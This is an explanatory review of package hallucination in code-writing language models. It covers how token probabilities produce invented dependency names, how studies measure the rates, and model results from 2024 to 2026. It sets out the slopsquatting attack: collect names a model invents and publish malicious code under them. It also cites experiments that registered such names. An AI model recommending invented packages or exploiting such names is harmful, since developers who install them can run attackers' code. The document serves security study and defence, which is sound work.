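# Why Code Models Invent Software Packages, and What Training Data Frequency Predicts

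## Packages, registries and how a model writes a dependency name

A package is a bundle of reusable code that a developer installs by name. Language models that write code sometimes generate instructions to install packages that do not exist, an error usually called package hallucination. Security researchers have studied this error since 2023.

One well-known invented package name is `huggingface-cli`. Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, put nearly 48,000 "how to" programming questions to four models from OpenAI, Google and Cohere. The answers included the command `pip install huggingface-cli`, although Python's public package index had no package by that name. Lanyado then uploaded an empty package under that name, and it drew more than 30,000 downloads in three months, as he reported in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* in March 2024. He also uploaded a dummy package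 named `blabladsa123` to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners.

The false package name was also a real command. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offered a command-line tool that users started by typing `huggingface-cli`, but the tool comes inside a package called `huggingface_hub`, as the company's *Hub Python Library documentation* explains. Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0* (2025) announced the command's replacement, `hf`. A person who knew the old command could have typed the wrong installation line without a model's help, so the 30,000 downloads are at best an upper limit on what the models caused.

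### Packages and registries

A program's dependencies are the packages it needs to run. To install one, the developer gives its name to a package manager, such as `pip` for Python or `npm` for JavaScript. The package manager looks the name up in a registry, the public index that maps package names to code, and downloads whatever it finds there. Python's registry is PyPI, JavaScript's is npm (the same name as the tool), and Rust's is crates.io.

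These registries are large and keep changing. PyPI had over 700,000 projects in January 2026, according to *Dispatch from PyPI Land* (Maria, 2026), an account by the index's support specialist. More than 130,000 new projects appeared during 2025 (PyPI, 2025). A model learns from text collected before a cutoff date, so its training data excludes packages that came later and may include names that have since disappeared.

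Almost anyone can add a package. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, notes that PyPI and npm require only an email address and don't review first-time uploads. Under its *Name Retention* policy, PyPI removes malware and empty packages that only reserve a name, which would have included Lanyado's `huggingface-cli`. Its maintainers also block some names in advance for security reasons. On crates.io, names go to whoever claims them first. The Rust Blog's *Update on the October 15, 2018 incident on crates.io* (2018) defended that system on practical grounds, arguing that squatters would insert random content if the registry required packages to have content, and that case-by-case rulings would lead to mistakes and regular controversies.

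In other languages, outsiders cannot claim some of the package names that models invent. Go packages are hosted at web addresses, such as a repository on the code-hosting site GitHub, and Lanyado found that many invented Go names pointed to accounts or domains that somebody already owned. The .NET registry reserves prefixes such as `Microsoft` and `AWSSDK` for their owners.

### Import names and install names

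A Python package has two names, the one that `pip install` takes and the import name, which appears inside the program in a line such as `import numpy`. The two usually match, as they do for NumPy, but this is a convention that PyPI does not enforce, as the Python Packaging User Guide explains in *Distribution package vs. import package*. The image library Pillow installs as `Pillow` but loads as `PIL`, because it began as a modified copy of an older library called PIL and kept the import name so that existing programs would need few changes. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) uses another common example, the computer-vision library that installs as `opencv-python` and loads as `cv2`.

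A correct import line is therefore no guide to which package to install. The packaging guide warns against installing `foo` merely because a program contains `import foo`, because the registry may hold an unrelated or even malicious package under that name. Models make the same mistake. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that recommends `google-protobuf` to a Python user who wants Protocol Buffers, Google's data exchange format. The import path `google.protobuf` is real, but PyPI lists no package called `google-protobuf`.

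In the strict sense, a package hallucination is a reference to a package that did not exist in the relevant registry when the model generated the text. This excludes recommendations of real packages that are wrong for the task. On 2 September 2026, Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that Raj and Sahu had given as examples of hallucinations and found all four on PyPI. One of them, `tabula`, formats plain-text tables and had its last release in 2012. A developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs `tabula-py`, so a model that suggests `pip install tabula` for that task recommends the wrong package but does not hallucinate one.

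A valid import can also be mistaken for an invented package. In JavaScript, the package `ember-source` provides the import `@ember/service`, but npm has no entry under that name. Researchers have miscounted invented names for this reason. Churilov first reported that five models had all invented the same 127 names, but later found that 26 of them were correct imports.

### How a model writes a name

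A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software that runs the model chooses one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Package names go through the same procedure as everything else, so the probability of a whole name is a product:

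P(name) = P(first token, given the text so far) × P(second token, given the text so far and the first token) × …

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text and code. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, selected set of data to adjust it for a particular task or style of answer.

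On 14 January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered the invented package name `react-codeshift` on npm. By then, 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions for AI agents to run it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces them all to one batch of 47 model-written instruction files from October 2025. He explains the name as a blend of two real tools: `jscodeshift`, which rewrites JavaScript code automatically, and `react-codemod`, which does the same for programs that use the React library.

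Suppose a user asks for a command that modernises old React code, and the model has just written `npx`, which downloads an npm package and runs it. The probabilities in this example are illustrative, and each half of a package name is one token, though a real model may split it more finely. For the first token of the name, the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to `react-`, 0.30 to `jscodeshift` and 0.10 to everything else. If the model picks `react-`, the next token is `codeshift` with probability 0.55, `codemod` with 0.35 and something else with 0.10.

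| Name | Calculation | Probability | A real tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `react-codeshift` | 0.60 × 0.55 | 0.33 | No |
| `jscodeshift` | 0.30 | 0.30 | Yes |
| `react-codemod` | 0.60 × 0.35 | 0.21 | Yes |
| All other names | 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.10 | 0.16 | Some |

Each half of the false name `react-codeshift` was the most likely choice at its step. Many React tools have names that begin with `react-`, and `codeshift` is the ending of a real tool that does similar work, but the combined name is invented. The two real names together have a higher probability (0.51) than the invented one, but each alone has a lower probability.

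Package names are easy for a model to invent because their parts recur so often. piwheels split the names on PyPI into words and counted `django` 17,464 times and `python` 12,648 times (*PyPI stats 2026*, 2026). A model that has learned these naming patterns can produce many plausible names, only some of which exist in the registry.

The output also depends on how the software chooses a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in this example it would write `react-codeshift` every time. Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the false name would appear in about a third of the answers.

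Temperature is a setting that adjusts the probabilities before the model picks a token. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so values below 1 favour the most likely tokens and values above 1 spread the choice more widely. At a temperature of 0.5, and with "everything else" counted as one token at each step, the probability of `react-codeshift` rises from 0.33 to about 0.54. A low temperature makes unlikely mistakes rarer, but it does not help when the mistake is the most likely continuation.

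*Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations to the probabilistic way in which models generate text, including random sampling errors. Random sampling can produce a false name, but it cannot be the whole cause, because greedy decoding involves no randomness and can produce one too.

Another question is whether the model's probabilities can help identify invented package names. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct.

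### No lookup, and no place for doubt

The model does not check the registry at any step in this procedure. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (Nesbitt, 2025), it predicts likely tokens from patterns in its training data, and sometimes the result is the name of a real package. A model that runs as an agent, with access to a terminal or a search tool, can look a name up before using it. Without such a tool, it has only what it learned in training. If `react-codemod` was common in the training data, the model may have learned to put `codemod` after `react-` nearly every time. If it was rare, general naming patterns have more influence. This is a reason to expect more errors on rare packages, but it is not yet evidence that they occur.

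Code also leaves little room for abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting that one does not know. In prose, a model can write "I am not sure which library does this", but a Python import statement needs a name after `import`, and a program that depends on a library will not run unless it names that library. The model could express doubt in a comment or in the text around the code, or it could avoid the dependency by writing the missing function itself. Either would depart from the usual form of a program, in which the imports stand at the top without remarks about whether the packages exist.

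Telling a model to say when it doesn't know the answer does not stop it from inventing packages. Lanyado included this instruction in his 2024 tests by using the default prompt from LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models. He expected it to make invented packages harder to obtain, but all four models still produced them. Spracklen and colleagues add that models present invented names in the same assured tone as real ones, so the reader gets no cue to check them.

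### Slopsquatting

When a developer tries to install a package whose name a model invented, the installation usually just fails, but the name becomes dangerous if somebody registers it. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker can prompt a model, collect the names it invents, and publish malicious code under one of them. Anyone who later receives the same suggestion and follows it will install that code. The attacker needs no contact with the victim and no more access to the model than an ordinary user has. Once the name is registered, checking that the package exists no longer protects developers.

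*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 2021 assessment rated the risk of code models suggesting malicious packages as low, and that it did not consider invented names. Lanyado, then at the company Vulcan Cyber, drew attention to invented names in June 2023. In *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* (2023), he showed ChatGPT recommending an npm package called `arangodb` that nobody had published, then simulated the attack with a harmless package of that name. His `huggingface-cli` experiment followed in 2024.

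The word "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025. Nesbitt, who works on open-source package data, was discussing with Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation how a registry's records of failed requests could reveal which missing names developers were trying to install. Larson suggested the word, and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon, where it caught on. Newer models still invent packages. In Churilov's tests of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the package references were to packages that did not exist.

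## How the rate of invented packages is measured

To measure how often a model invents packages, researchers give it a set of programming prompts, extract the package names from its answers and look up each name in a list of the registry's packages. The rate is the number of names missing from the list divided by the number of names extracted. Each step involves choices, some of which change the result by more than the gap between two competing models.

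### Choosing prompts and generating answers

Spracklen and colleagues took half of their prompts from the most upvoted Stack Overflow questions under 240 topic tags. They created the other half by having the open model Llama 2 turn each description of the 5,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI and on npm into a one-sentence coding request. Sixteen models answered the Python prompts and 14 of them also answered the JavaScript prompts, for a total of 576,000 answers.

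Any prompt made from a popular package can be solved with at least one well-known package. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) also uses such prompts, with 4,000 tasks built from the 1,000 most popular packages in each of four registries. If models do worse on obscure libraries, results from these prompts overstate how well they do on such work.

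Other prompts make invention more likely. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, distinguish natural hallucinations from induced ones, where the prompt itself asks for a package that does not exist. Induced hallucinations occurred at nearly double the natural rate, although the team made far fewer attempts to induce them. Raj and Sahu wrote 300 prompts, of which 105 were adversarial. Their system gave up on a prompt if the model kept producing suspect names, which happened with none of the data-engineering tasks but with 73 percent of the prompts in the worst adversarial group. An average over such a mixture depends mostly on how many adversarial prompts it includes.

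### Extracting the names

An answer may contain no installation command at all, only import lines, and an import line names a module rather than a package. For this reason Spracklen and colleagues did not count import lines. They collected names in three other ways:

- They searched the answer for `pip install` and `npm install` commands. The prompts did not ask for these, and they occurred in about 7 percent of the output.
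- They gave the code back to the model that had written it and asked which packages it needed to run.
- They showed the model the original task again, without the code, and asked which packages would be useful for solving it.

Only about 3 percent of the 2.2 million package names the team counted came from install commands. The other 97 percent came from the two follow-up questions, so the published rates mainly describe what models recommend when asked for packages. A model can recommend a package that its program never loads. It can also import an invented package in its code but leave the name out of its later reply, so the name is never counted.

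The wording of the questions may matter too. Both told the model to begin its reply with a package name unless there was no code to look at, so a model whose program used only Python's built-in modules had no permitted way to answer that no package was needed. Spracklen and colleagues defend the questions as realistic, since a developer whose program fails over a missing package may well ask the model what to install. That is reasonable for a person using a chat window, but less so for an agent that writes a program and runs it.

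Churilov reused the same prompts but took the names from the answers themselves, mainly from install commands and import lines. In one answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote `require('@opentelemetry/auto')`, which tries to load a package that does not exist, directly above a line that loads the real `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`. The two studies therefore count different things, so a comparison between them is less exact than it looks.

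Djire and colleagues asked for a list of packages and then for a complete program for the same tasks. They tested several remedies, including having the model criticise and revise its own answer. This lowered the average rate of invented packages in lists, but in complete programs it increased the number of both invented and real names, so a result about recommendations may not carry over to code.

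### Dividing

Studies report two different rates:

mention-level rate = invented package references ÷ all package references

generation-level rate = answers with at least one invented package ÷ all answers scored

Spracklen and colleagues report the mention-level rate, which is the share of package names that are invented. Krishna and colleagues report the generation-level rate, which is the share of answers that contain at least one invented name. The generation-level rate is usually higher because an answer that names several packages has several chances to include an invented one. If each name had an independent 5 percent chance of being invented, an answer with three names would have about a 14 percent chance (1 − 0.95³) of containing at least one invented name. The two rates are easy to confuse. An early version of Churilov's paper described Spracklen's rates as shares of answers, when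 they are shares of package names.

There are also two ways to average the mention-level rate over many prompts. The micro average pools all the names, while the macro average calculates a rate for each prompt and then takes the mean:

micro average = total invented names ÷ total names

macro average = (1 ÷ number of prompts) × the sum, over all prompts, of (invented names ÷ names in that answer)

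Djire and colleagues, who report both, score an answer that names no packages as zero in the macro average. Four invented answers show how far the figures can differ:

| Answer | Packages named | Invented | Rate for this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| C | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| D | 0 | 0 | scored as 0% |

The micro average is 8/14, or 57 percent, and answer C accounts for most of it. The macro average is (0 + 50 + 70 + 0) ÷ 4 = 30 percent. The generation-level rate is 2/4, or 50 percent. Excluding the empty answer D would raise the macro average to 40 percent and the generation-level rate to 67 percent, but would not change the micro average.

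For Rust tasks, the small model Qwen-1.5b had a micro average of 63.1 percent but a macro average of 39.8 percent. Djire and colleagues conclude that prompts that produce long lists of packages also produce a larger share of invented ones. Scoring empty answers as zero also lowers the macro average, so a model can improve its score by naming no packages.

Refusals raise a similar problem. Suppose a model declines 30 of 100 prompts and invents a package in 7 of the other 70 answers. Its generation-level rate is 10 percent if refusals are excluded and 7 percent if they are counted. The mention-level rate is the same either way, since a refusal contains no package names, but it can still fall if the model declines the prompts on which it would have invented packages. In the early versions of his paper, Churilov excluded refusals from the rates and warned that the remaining answers might not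 be a random sample. Refusals in those versions ranged from 1.3 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 32.1 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, which he ran at its lowest reasoning setting.

Refusals also need a careful definition. Churilov identified them partly by length, treating answers of fewer than 20 characters as degenerate. Spracklen's instructions, however, told models to reply "None" if a question needed no code. In any study that kept this instruction, a length rule would count "None" as a refusal.

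### Names that only look invented

A name missing from the list is only a candidate hallucination, because it could be missing for several other reasons. Suppose a Python answer contains six names. Two are ordinary packages, `numpy` and `requests`. One is `os`, a module that comes with Python, and one is `cv2`, the import name of `opencv-python`. The fifth is a package that somebody registered after the researchers downloaded their list but before the model wrote its answer, and only the sixth is invented.

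| Correction applied | Names still counted as invented | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | `os`, `cv2`, the new package, the invented name | 4/6 = 67% |
| Accept standard-library modules | `cv2`, the new package, the invented name | 3/6 = 50% |
| Match import names to packages | the new package, the invented name | 2/6 = 33% |
| Use a list from the time of the answer | the invented name | 1/6 = 17% |

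A researcher who excludes `os` from the count because it is not a package reference would get a rate of 1/5 instead of 1/6.

The standard library is the set of modules that come with a language. Python's standard-library modules are normally missing from PyPI because the index rejects uploads under their names. In *Allow nntplib on PyPI*, Matěj ran into this rule when trying to publish `nntplib` as a separate package while Python was dropping it from the standard library. Because modules can be removed this way, a list of standard-library modules has to match a particular version of the language.

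Djire and colleagues calculated every rate with and without such a list. For Python, the average rate across eight small open models under ordinary sampling was 32.3 percent without the list and 24.7 percent with it. The gap was largest, at 9.4 points, when the models revised their own answers. In Ruby it never exceeded 2.5 points. The list also changed which remedy looked better. Without it, greedy decoding had a lower rate than self-revision (27.4 against 28.4 percent), but with it, self-revision had the lower rate (19.0 against 19.3 percent).

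Churilov found no standard-library modules among his candidates because his extraction program had already removed them. Djire and colleagues asked for lists of packages, received many built-in modules, and kept them in the count to see how much they affected the result. The 9.4 points are the error in a pipeline with no filter, so subtracting them from every earlier result would be wrong. Spracklen's study was released with a list of Node.js core modules and lists of known false positives.

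**Import names, malformed names and old lists.** The first versions of Churilov's paper compared answers from April 2026 with the package lists that came with Spracklen's study, which dated from January 2024. Any package registered in between counted as invented. The fourth version, published in November 2026, checked the names against the live registries and sorted the mistakes by cause. Over all five models, 7,955 candidate mentions fell to 6,363:

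| Outcome | Mentions | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Import name of a real package | 906 | 11.4% |
| Malformed name | 305 | 3.8% |
| Package already existed | 299 | 3.8% |
| Status unknown | 75 | 0.9% |
| Other | 7 | 0.1% |
| Still counted as invented | 6,363 | 80.0% |

The corrections thus removed one candidate in five. Earlier versions had given higher rates, which other writers still quote.

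Import names caused more than half of the errors. In the early versions, one of the names most often wrongly counted as invented was `mpl-toolkits`, which is part of the plotting library Matplotlib and has no package of its own. A correction for import names has to consider where the name appeared, or it will also count mistaken install commands as correct. For example, `import rest_framework` is the correct way to load a popular toolkit for web services, but `pip install rest-framework` is an error because the package is called `djangorestframework`.

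Malformed names are mistakes by the extraction program. Churilov's filter removes file paths, template placeholders and prefixes such as `node:`, which marks a built-in module. Raj and Sahu's first program searched the whole answer, including the explanatory text, and picked up words such as `github` and `python` and abbreviations such as `np`, short for NumPy. With that version, 79 percent of runs still had a flagged name after a retry. Restricting the search to code and parsing it properly lowered the figure to 57 percent, and adding a table of 24 import names lowered it to 30 percent. The three versions ran on overlapping but different sets of prompts, and the last step also replaced mismatched classifier files, so the import table may not account for all of the final drop. Still, much of the original figure came from the extraction program rather than the model.

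### A moving answer key

An old package list makes real packages added since then look invented. If somebody registers an invented name after the model writes it, the answer will be counted as correct when checked against a later list. The documentation for garak, the testing tool that Krishna and colleagues used, warns of both errors. Garak's lists for PyPI and npm date from 31 October 2024. To avoid both errors, names need to be checked against the registry as it stood when the model generated the text, which requires knowing when each package first appeared.

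Krishna and colleagues use a different date, the model's knowledge cutoff. They also count a package as hallucinated if it was first registered after the cutoff, because the model could not have learned about it. Where no cutoff is known, they use a date 90 days before the model's release. In the example above, if the new package appeared after the cutoff, it would still count as invented, and the final rate would be 2/6. This definition tests whether the model could have known the name, rather than whether an installation would have found anything, as the usual definition does.

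Some names counted as invented belong to deleted packages, but these explain almost none of the errors in one study. Spracklen and colleagues identified 12,871 packages that were on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 and later removed, and only 133 of them appeared among the models' invented names.

The size of the registry also matters. In January 2025 npm listed about 3.4 million packages, PyPI 605,000 and crates.io 170,000. Krishna and colleagues suggest that an arbitrary name is more likely to exist in a larger registry, which could make models look more accurate in JavaScript than in Rust. They had only three registries to compare, too few to separate this effect from differences in the amount of training data.

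Churilov's fourth version also measured how often invented names later become real packages. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (1.1 percent) were registered within about six months, so checking names a few months late misses few inventions. At least one of the new packages contained malware. The others may include ordinary projects whose developers happened to choose the same plausible name.

An accident also let the study test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent PyPI's security team and the security company Socket a confidential list of the names that all five models invented. The next day, he uploaded the list to a public repository by mistake. He noticed in July but didn't remove it from the repository's full history until November, by which time somebody had made a public copy. Churilov detected no effect of the exposure on registrations,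 but this is weak evidence that publication is harmless. The list held 127 names at the time, and at a rate of 1.1 percent, one or two of them would have gained a package anyway, so only a large effect would have been visible. In September, Schipper found that somebody had registered `css-color-stop`, one of three npm names that an early version of the paper had printed as examples.

At least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malware at some point. After a registry deletes a malicious package, a simple lookup may return the same result as if the package had never been there, so a researcher needs records of past malware to tell the two cases apart.

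### When the package exists but is the wrong one

All these corrections concern missing names. A lookup cannot catch a model that suggests `tabula` where the task needs `tabula-py`, because PyPI lists both. Schipper found the same problem with `haystack`, which on PyPI is a program for searching a computer's memory, last updated in 2017. The well-known framework for building applications on language models is `haystack-ai`. The mention-level rate counts both `tabula` and `haystack` as correct.

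Some of these names may have been registered to exploit hallucinations. Krishna and colleagues point to a `langchain` package in the Ruby registry that appears unrelated to the LangChain project, whose Ruby package is `langchainrb`. Spracklen and colleagues note that their own list may have contained malicious packages registered under hallucinated names, and therefore call their rates a lower bound. This is true only for that source of error, because import names and other false positives that escaped their filters would push the rates up.

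Raj and Sahu tried to detect packages that exist but are unsuitable, using a classifier that relies mainly on a package's number of maintainers and whether it links to a GitHub page. It flagged 90 names that were on PyPI, about half of the names their system labeled as hallucinated. Many of these flags are doubtful. The system checks its table of import names only when PyPI has no package under the name, and PyPI does have an old package called `pil`. A program that correctly loads Pillow with `import PIL` could therefore be flagged, and `pil` accounts for 36 of the 90 flags. Another 18 flags are for `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which are also the correct import names of well-known packages, so up to 54 of the 90 flags may be on correct code. Checking this would require knowing whether each name came from an import line or an install command.

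Schipper's check of his own records shows that a successful lookup proves little. He collected 34 package names from installation commands that his AI agents had proposed in August 2026. The only one missing from the registries was a package of his own that he had never published. The first version of his script had also picked up the ordinary words `installation`, `both` and `binaries` from the agents' prose. All three were registered names, though one had no published versions.

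Djire and colleagues propose a measure of whether a package suits the task. For each task, they group the package whose description inspired it with the packages whose descriptions are most similar, and calculate the share of the model's suggestions that fall in that group. The average was about 13 percent when the group contained only the original package and 15 percent when it contained ten packages. This test is strict, and suggestions outside the group may still be useful. For example, a program that downloads PDF files and extracts their tables may need a general library for web requests, whose description has little in common with that of a PDF tool.

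## Rates by model, language and year

In 2024, commercial models invented about 5 percent of their package references. Open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, invented more than 20 percent. By 2026 a large open model had matched the commercial models, but small open models still invented between 16 and 48 percent of the packages they named. A model's size usually means its number of weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers it learns in training.

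### The 2024 baseline

In the survey by Spracklen and colleagues, 440,445 of the package references (19.7 percent) were to packages that did not exist. These references contained 205,474 different invented names. The rate of invented references averaged 5.2 percent for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7 percent for the 13 open models. The table shows the mention-level rates for ten of the models, with sizes in billions of parameters (B).

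| Model | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.59% | 4.00% |
| GPT-4 | 4.05% | 5.29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.76% | 8.65% |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 13.63% | 27.45% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.61% | 24.06% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 16.53% | 17.12% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.71% | 24.79% |
| Code Llama 7B | 26.12% | 35.71% |
| Code Llama 13B | 18.03% | 28.62% |
| Code Llama 34B | 21.15% | 34.57% |

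The gap between commercial and open models reflects several differences. Nearly all the open models had 34 billion parameters or fewer, and the team ran them in quantized form, with the weights stored at lower numerical precision to save memory. OpenAI chose the size and precision of its own models.

Larger models did not always have lower rates than smaller ones in the same family. Code Llama 13B had lower rates than Code Llama 34B in both languages, and the smallest DeepSeek model had the lowest Python rate of any open model. In JavaScript, however, the DeepSeek models' rates fell with each increase in size.

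Spracklen and colleagues also found that models that named a wider variety of packages tended to invent more packages. The GPT models named a smaller set of well-known packages, so their low rates may partly reflect this narrower range as well as more accurate recall of the registry.

### Model size and coding ability

Krishna and colleagues tested 11 models in JavaScript, Python and Rust. They combined seven ways of phrasing a request with 13 tasks and ran each combination five times, for 455 answers from each model in each language. On average, 14.73 percent of the JavaScript answers contained an invented package, compared with 23.14 percent in Python and 24.74 percent in Rust. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.22 percent, or one answer in 455, to 46.15 percent, for IBM's Granite 3.0 in Python.

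These are generation-level rates, and two features of the prompts made invented names more likely. One phrasing asked for five libraries at once, and some tasks concerned obscure technology, such as drawing a schematic on a Tektronix 4051, a desktop computer from the 1970s.

Larger models invented packages less often overall. The correlation between the rate of invented packages and the logarithm of model size was −0.59, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Krishna and colleagues calculated that chance would produce a correlation this strong about three times in 10,000. That is the probability 33 independent data points would give, but the data came from 11 models in three languages each, so the evidence is weaker than it appears.

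Model size is only part of the explanation, as three versions of Llama 3.1 70B show. Meta's original had an average rate of 22.78 percent across the three languages, worse than the 15.24 percent of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Dracarys, which Abacus.AI made by training the 70B model further, had a rate of 12.75 percent, and NVIDIA's version, Nemotron, had a rate of only 1.76 percent. Fine-tuning can thus change the rate more than a ninefold difference in size does, although part of the effect could come from how often each version names any package.

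Scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, predicted the rate better than model size did, with a correlation of −0.79. Krishna and colleagues suggest using coding benchmarks as a rough guide to a model's tendency to invent packages. How well this works depends heavily on the benchmark, because the correlation with MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, was only −0.29. Models built for coding had higher rates than general-purpose ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when GPT-4o was excluded.

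### Frontier models in 2026

In late April 2026, Churilov ran Spracklen's prompts on five newer models. Each model answered every prompt once, giving 199,840 answers in total, with five missing. The first three columns of figures below are mention-level rates, and the last two are generation-level rates. The final column excludes refusals, based on the refusal rates Churilov reports.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both languages | All answers | Answers without refusals |
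|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

The differences among Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini in the share of package references that are invented are small enough to be due to chance. The ranking also depends on whether references or answers are counted. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of invented references. It has the lowest share of answers containing one because it refused 31.5 percent of the prompts, and it ranks in the middle when refusals are excluded.

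Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest of these rates, still made 1,098 references to nonexistent packages, using 605 different names.

Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are at the level of the best commercial models of 2024. He compares Haiku's 3.63 percent with GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59 percent, but the GPT-4 Turbo figure covers only Python. Its pooled rate for Python and JavaScript references is 3.76 percent, so the best model of each year had nearly the same rate.

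The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer an outlier, but it was also far larger than the open models of 2024. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) lists it at 671 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the largest DeepSeek model in Spracklen's survey, though it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. An open model can therefore match commercial ones, but this result doesn't show that open models in general have caught up.

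Churilov suggests that training data may have improved about as far as it can in this respect, and that companies now use similar methods after pretraining. He tested neither idea. He also included only leading models, which narrows the range, and he notes that smaller models may still have rates like those of 2024.

**Haiku and Sonnet.** Claude Haiku 4.5 invented packages at a lower overall rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6, although it is the smaller and cheaper model. In earlier versions of his paper, Churilov partly attributed this to extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. He withdrew that explanation after finding that his program had not turned the mode on for either model, and he now offers no mechanism.

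Haiku's advantage over Sonnet came from Python and from the prompts based on package descriptions. Sonnet had the lower rate in JavaScript. On the older Stack Overflow questions, Haiku's rate was 2.03 percent and Sonnet's was 2.00 percent. On the newer ones, Sonnet's rate was lower, at 2.56 percent against Haiku's 3.46 percent. Sonnet refused or gave no usable code for 18.8 percent of the prompts, compared with 1.3 percent for Haiku, so the two models' rates cover somewhat different sets of tasks.

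The 2024 figures for Code Llama and DeepSeek also include such exceptions, which are a reason not to assume that the larger model in a family is always safer.

### Small open models

Models that fit on a single graphics card still have much higher rates. Djire and colleagues tested eight open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. The overall rates ranged from 16.1 percent for Mistral 7B to 47.9 percent for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, or about 3 to 13 times those of Churilov's models. In the three families with two sizes, the larger model was much better:

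| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3B: 39.2% | 6.7B: 20.9% | 18.3 points |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 38.2% | 4B: 18.4% | 19.8 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5B: 47.9% | 3B: 27.6% | 20.3 points |

Model size predicted the rate poorly across families. Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 29.7 percent, nearly twice that of the slightly smaller Mistral 7B. Llama also named about three and a half times as many Python packages for the same prompts, which fits Spracklen's finding that models that suggest more varied packages invent more.

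Part of the gap between these models and Churilov's may come from the test, since these rates are for lists of recommended packages rather than for package names in answers. Djire and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 1, but this explains little of the gap, because greedy decoding lowered the average over all models and languages only from 29.7 to 25.6 percent.

Spracklen and colleagues found that the rate of invented packages from OpenAI's models rose only slightly as temperature increased from 0 to 1, then sharply up to the maximum of 2, where GPT-3.5 reached 31.8 percent. At their highest temperature settings, the open models produced more invented packages than real ones.

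### Python and JavaScript

In 2024, all 14 models that Spracklen and colleagues tested in both languages had higher rates in JavaScript. In 2026, all five of Churilov's models had higher rates in Python. Comparing only the commercial models of 2024 with the 2026 models shows where the change occurred:

| Models | Python, average (range) | JavaScript, average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT models, 2024 | 4.5% (3.59–5.76%) | 6.0% (4.00–8.65%) |
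| Five models, 2026 | 5.3% (4.38–5.95%) | 2.4% (1.67–2.93%) |

The overall rate was similar in the two years, but the JavaScript rate fell by more than half while the Python rate rose slightly.

Researchers have used npm's size to explain both results. According to Churilov, Spracklen's team attributed JavaScript's higher rate to npm's larger and more fragmented set of names. Krishna's explanation is that more of a model's guesses happen to exist in a large registry, which would make JavaScript's rate lower. Both effects are possible, so registry size alone does not predict which language will do worse.

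Churilov proposes that recent models have learned npm's naming habits better than Python's. Python package names may contain single words, underscores, dots or hyphens, and may differ from the import name, which gives a model more ways to produce a plausible but wrong name. This could explain why Python is harder, but nobody has tested whether it explains the change since 2024.

The difference between the languages was less clear in 2024 than it appears from the overall rates. On prompts based on package descriptions, GPT-4 Turbo already had a lower rate in JavaScript (2.57 percent) than in Python (3.29 percent), and so did three of the other 13 models. These four models had higher overall rates in JavaScript only because of the Stack Overflow questions. Those questions produced higher rates than the description-based prompts in 29 of Spracklen's 30 tests, but lower rates for every model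 in Churilov's tests.

A difference in method could explain both reversals. Spracklen's follow-up questions pressed models to name a package even when the task needed none, and Churilov's method did not. In Churilov's data, JavaScript accounted for half the prompts but only about 30 percent of the package references, which suggests that many JavaScript questions needed no package. Forcing a model to name one anyway would raise the JavaScript rate, especially on Stack Overflow questions. Testing this explanation would require applying both methods to the same models.

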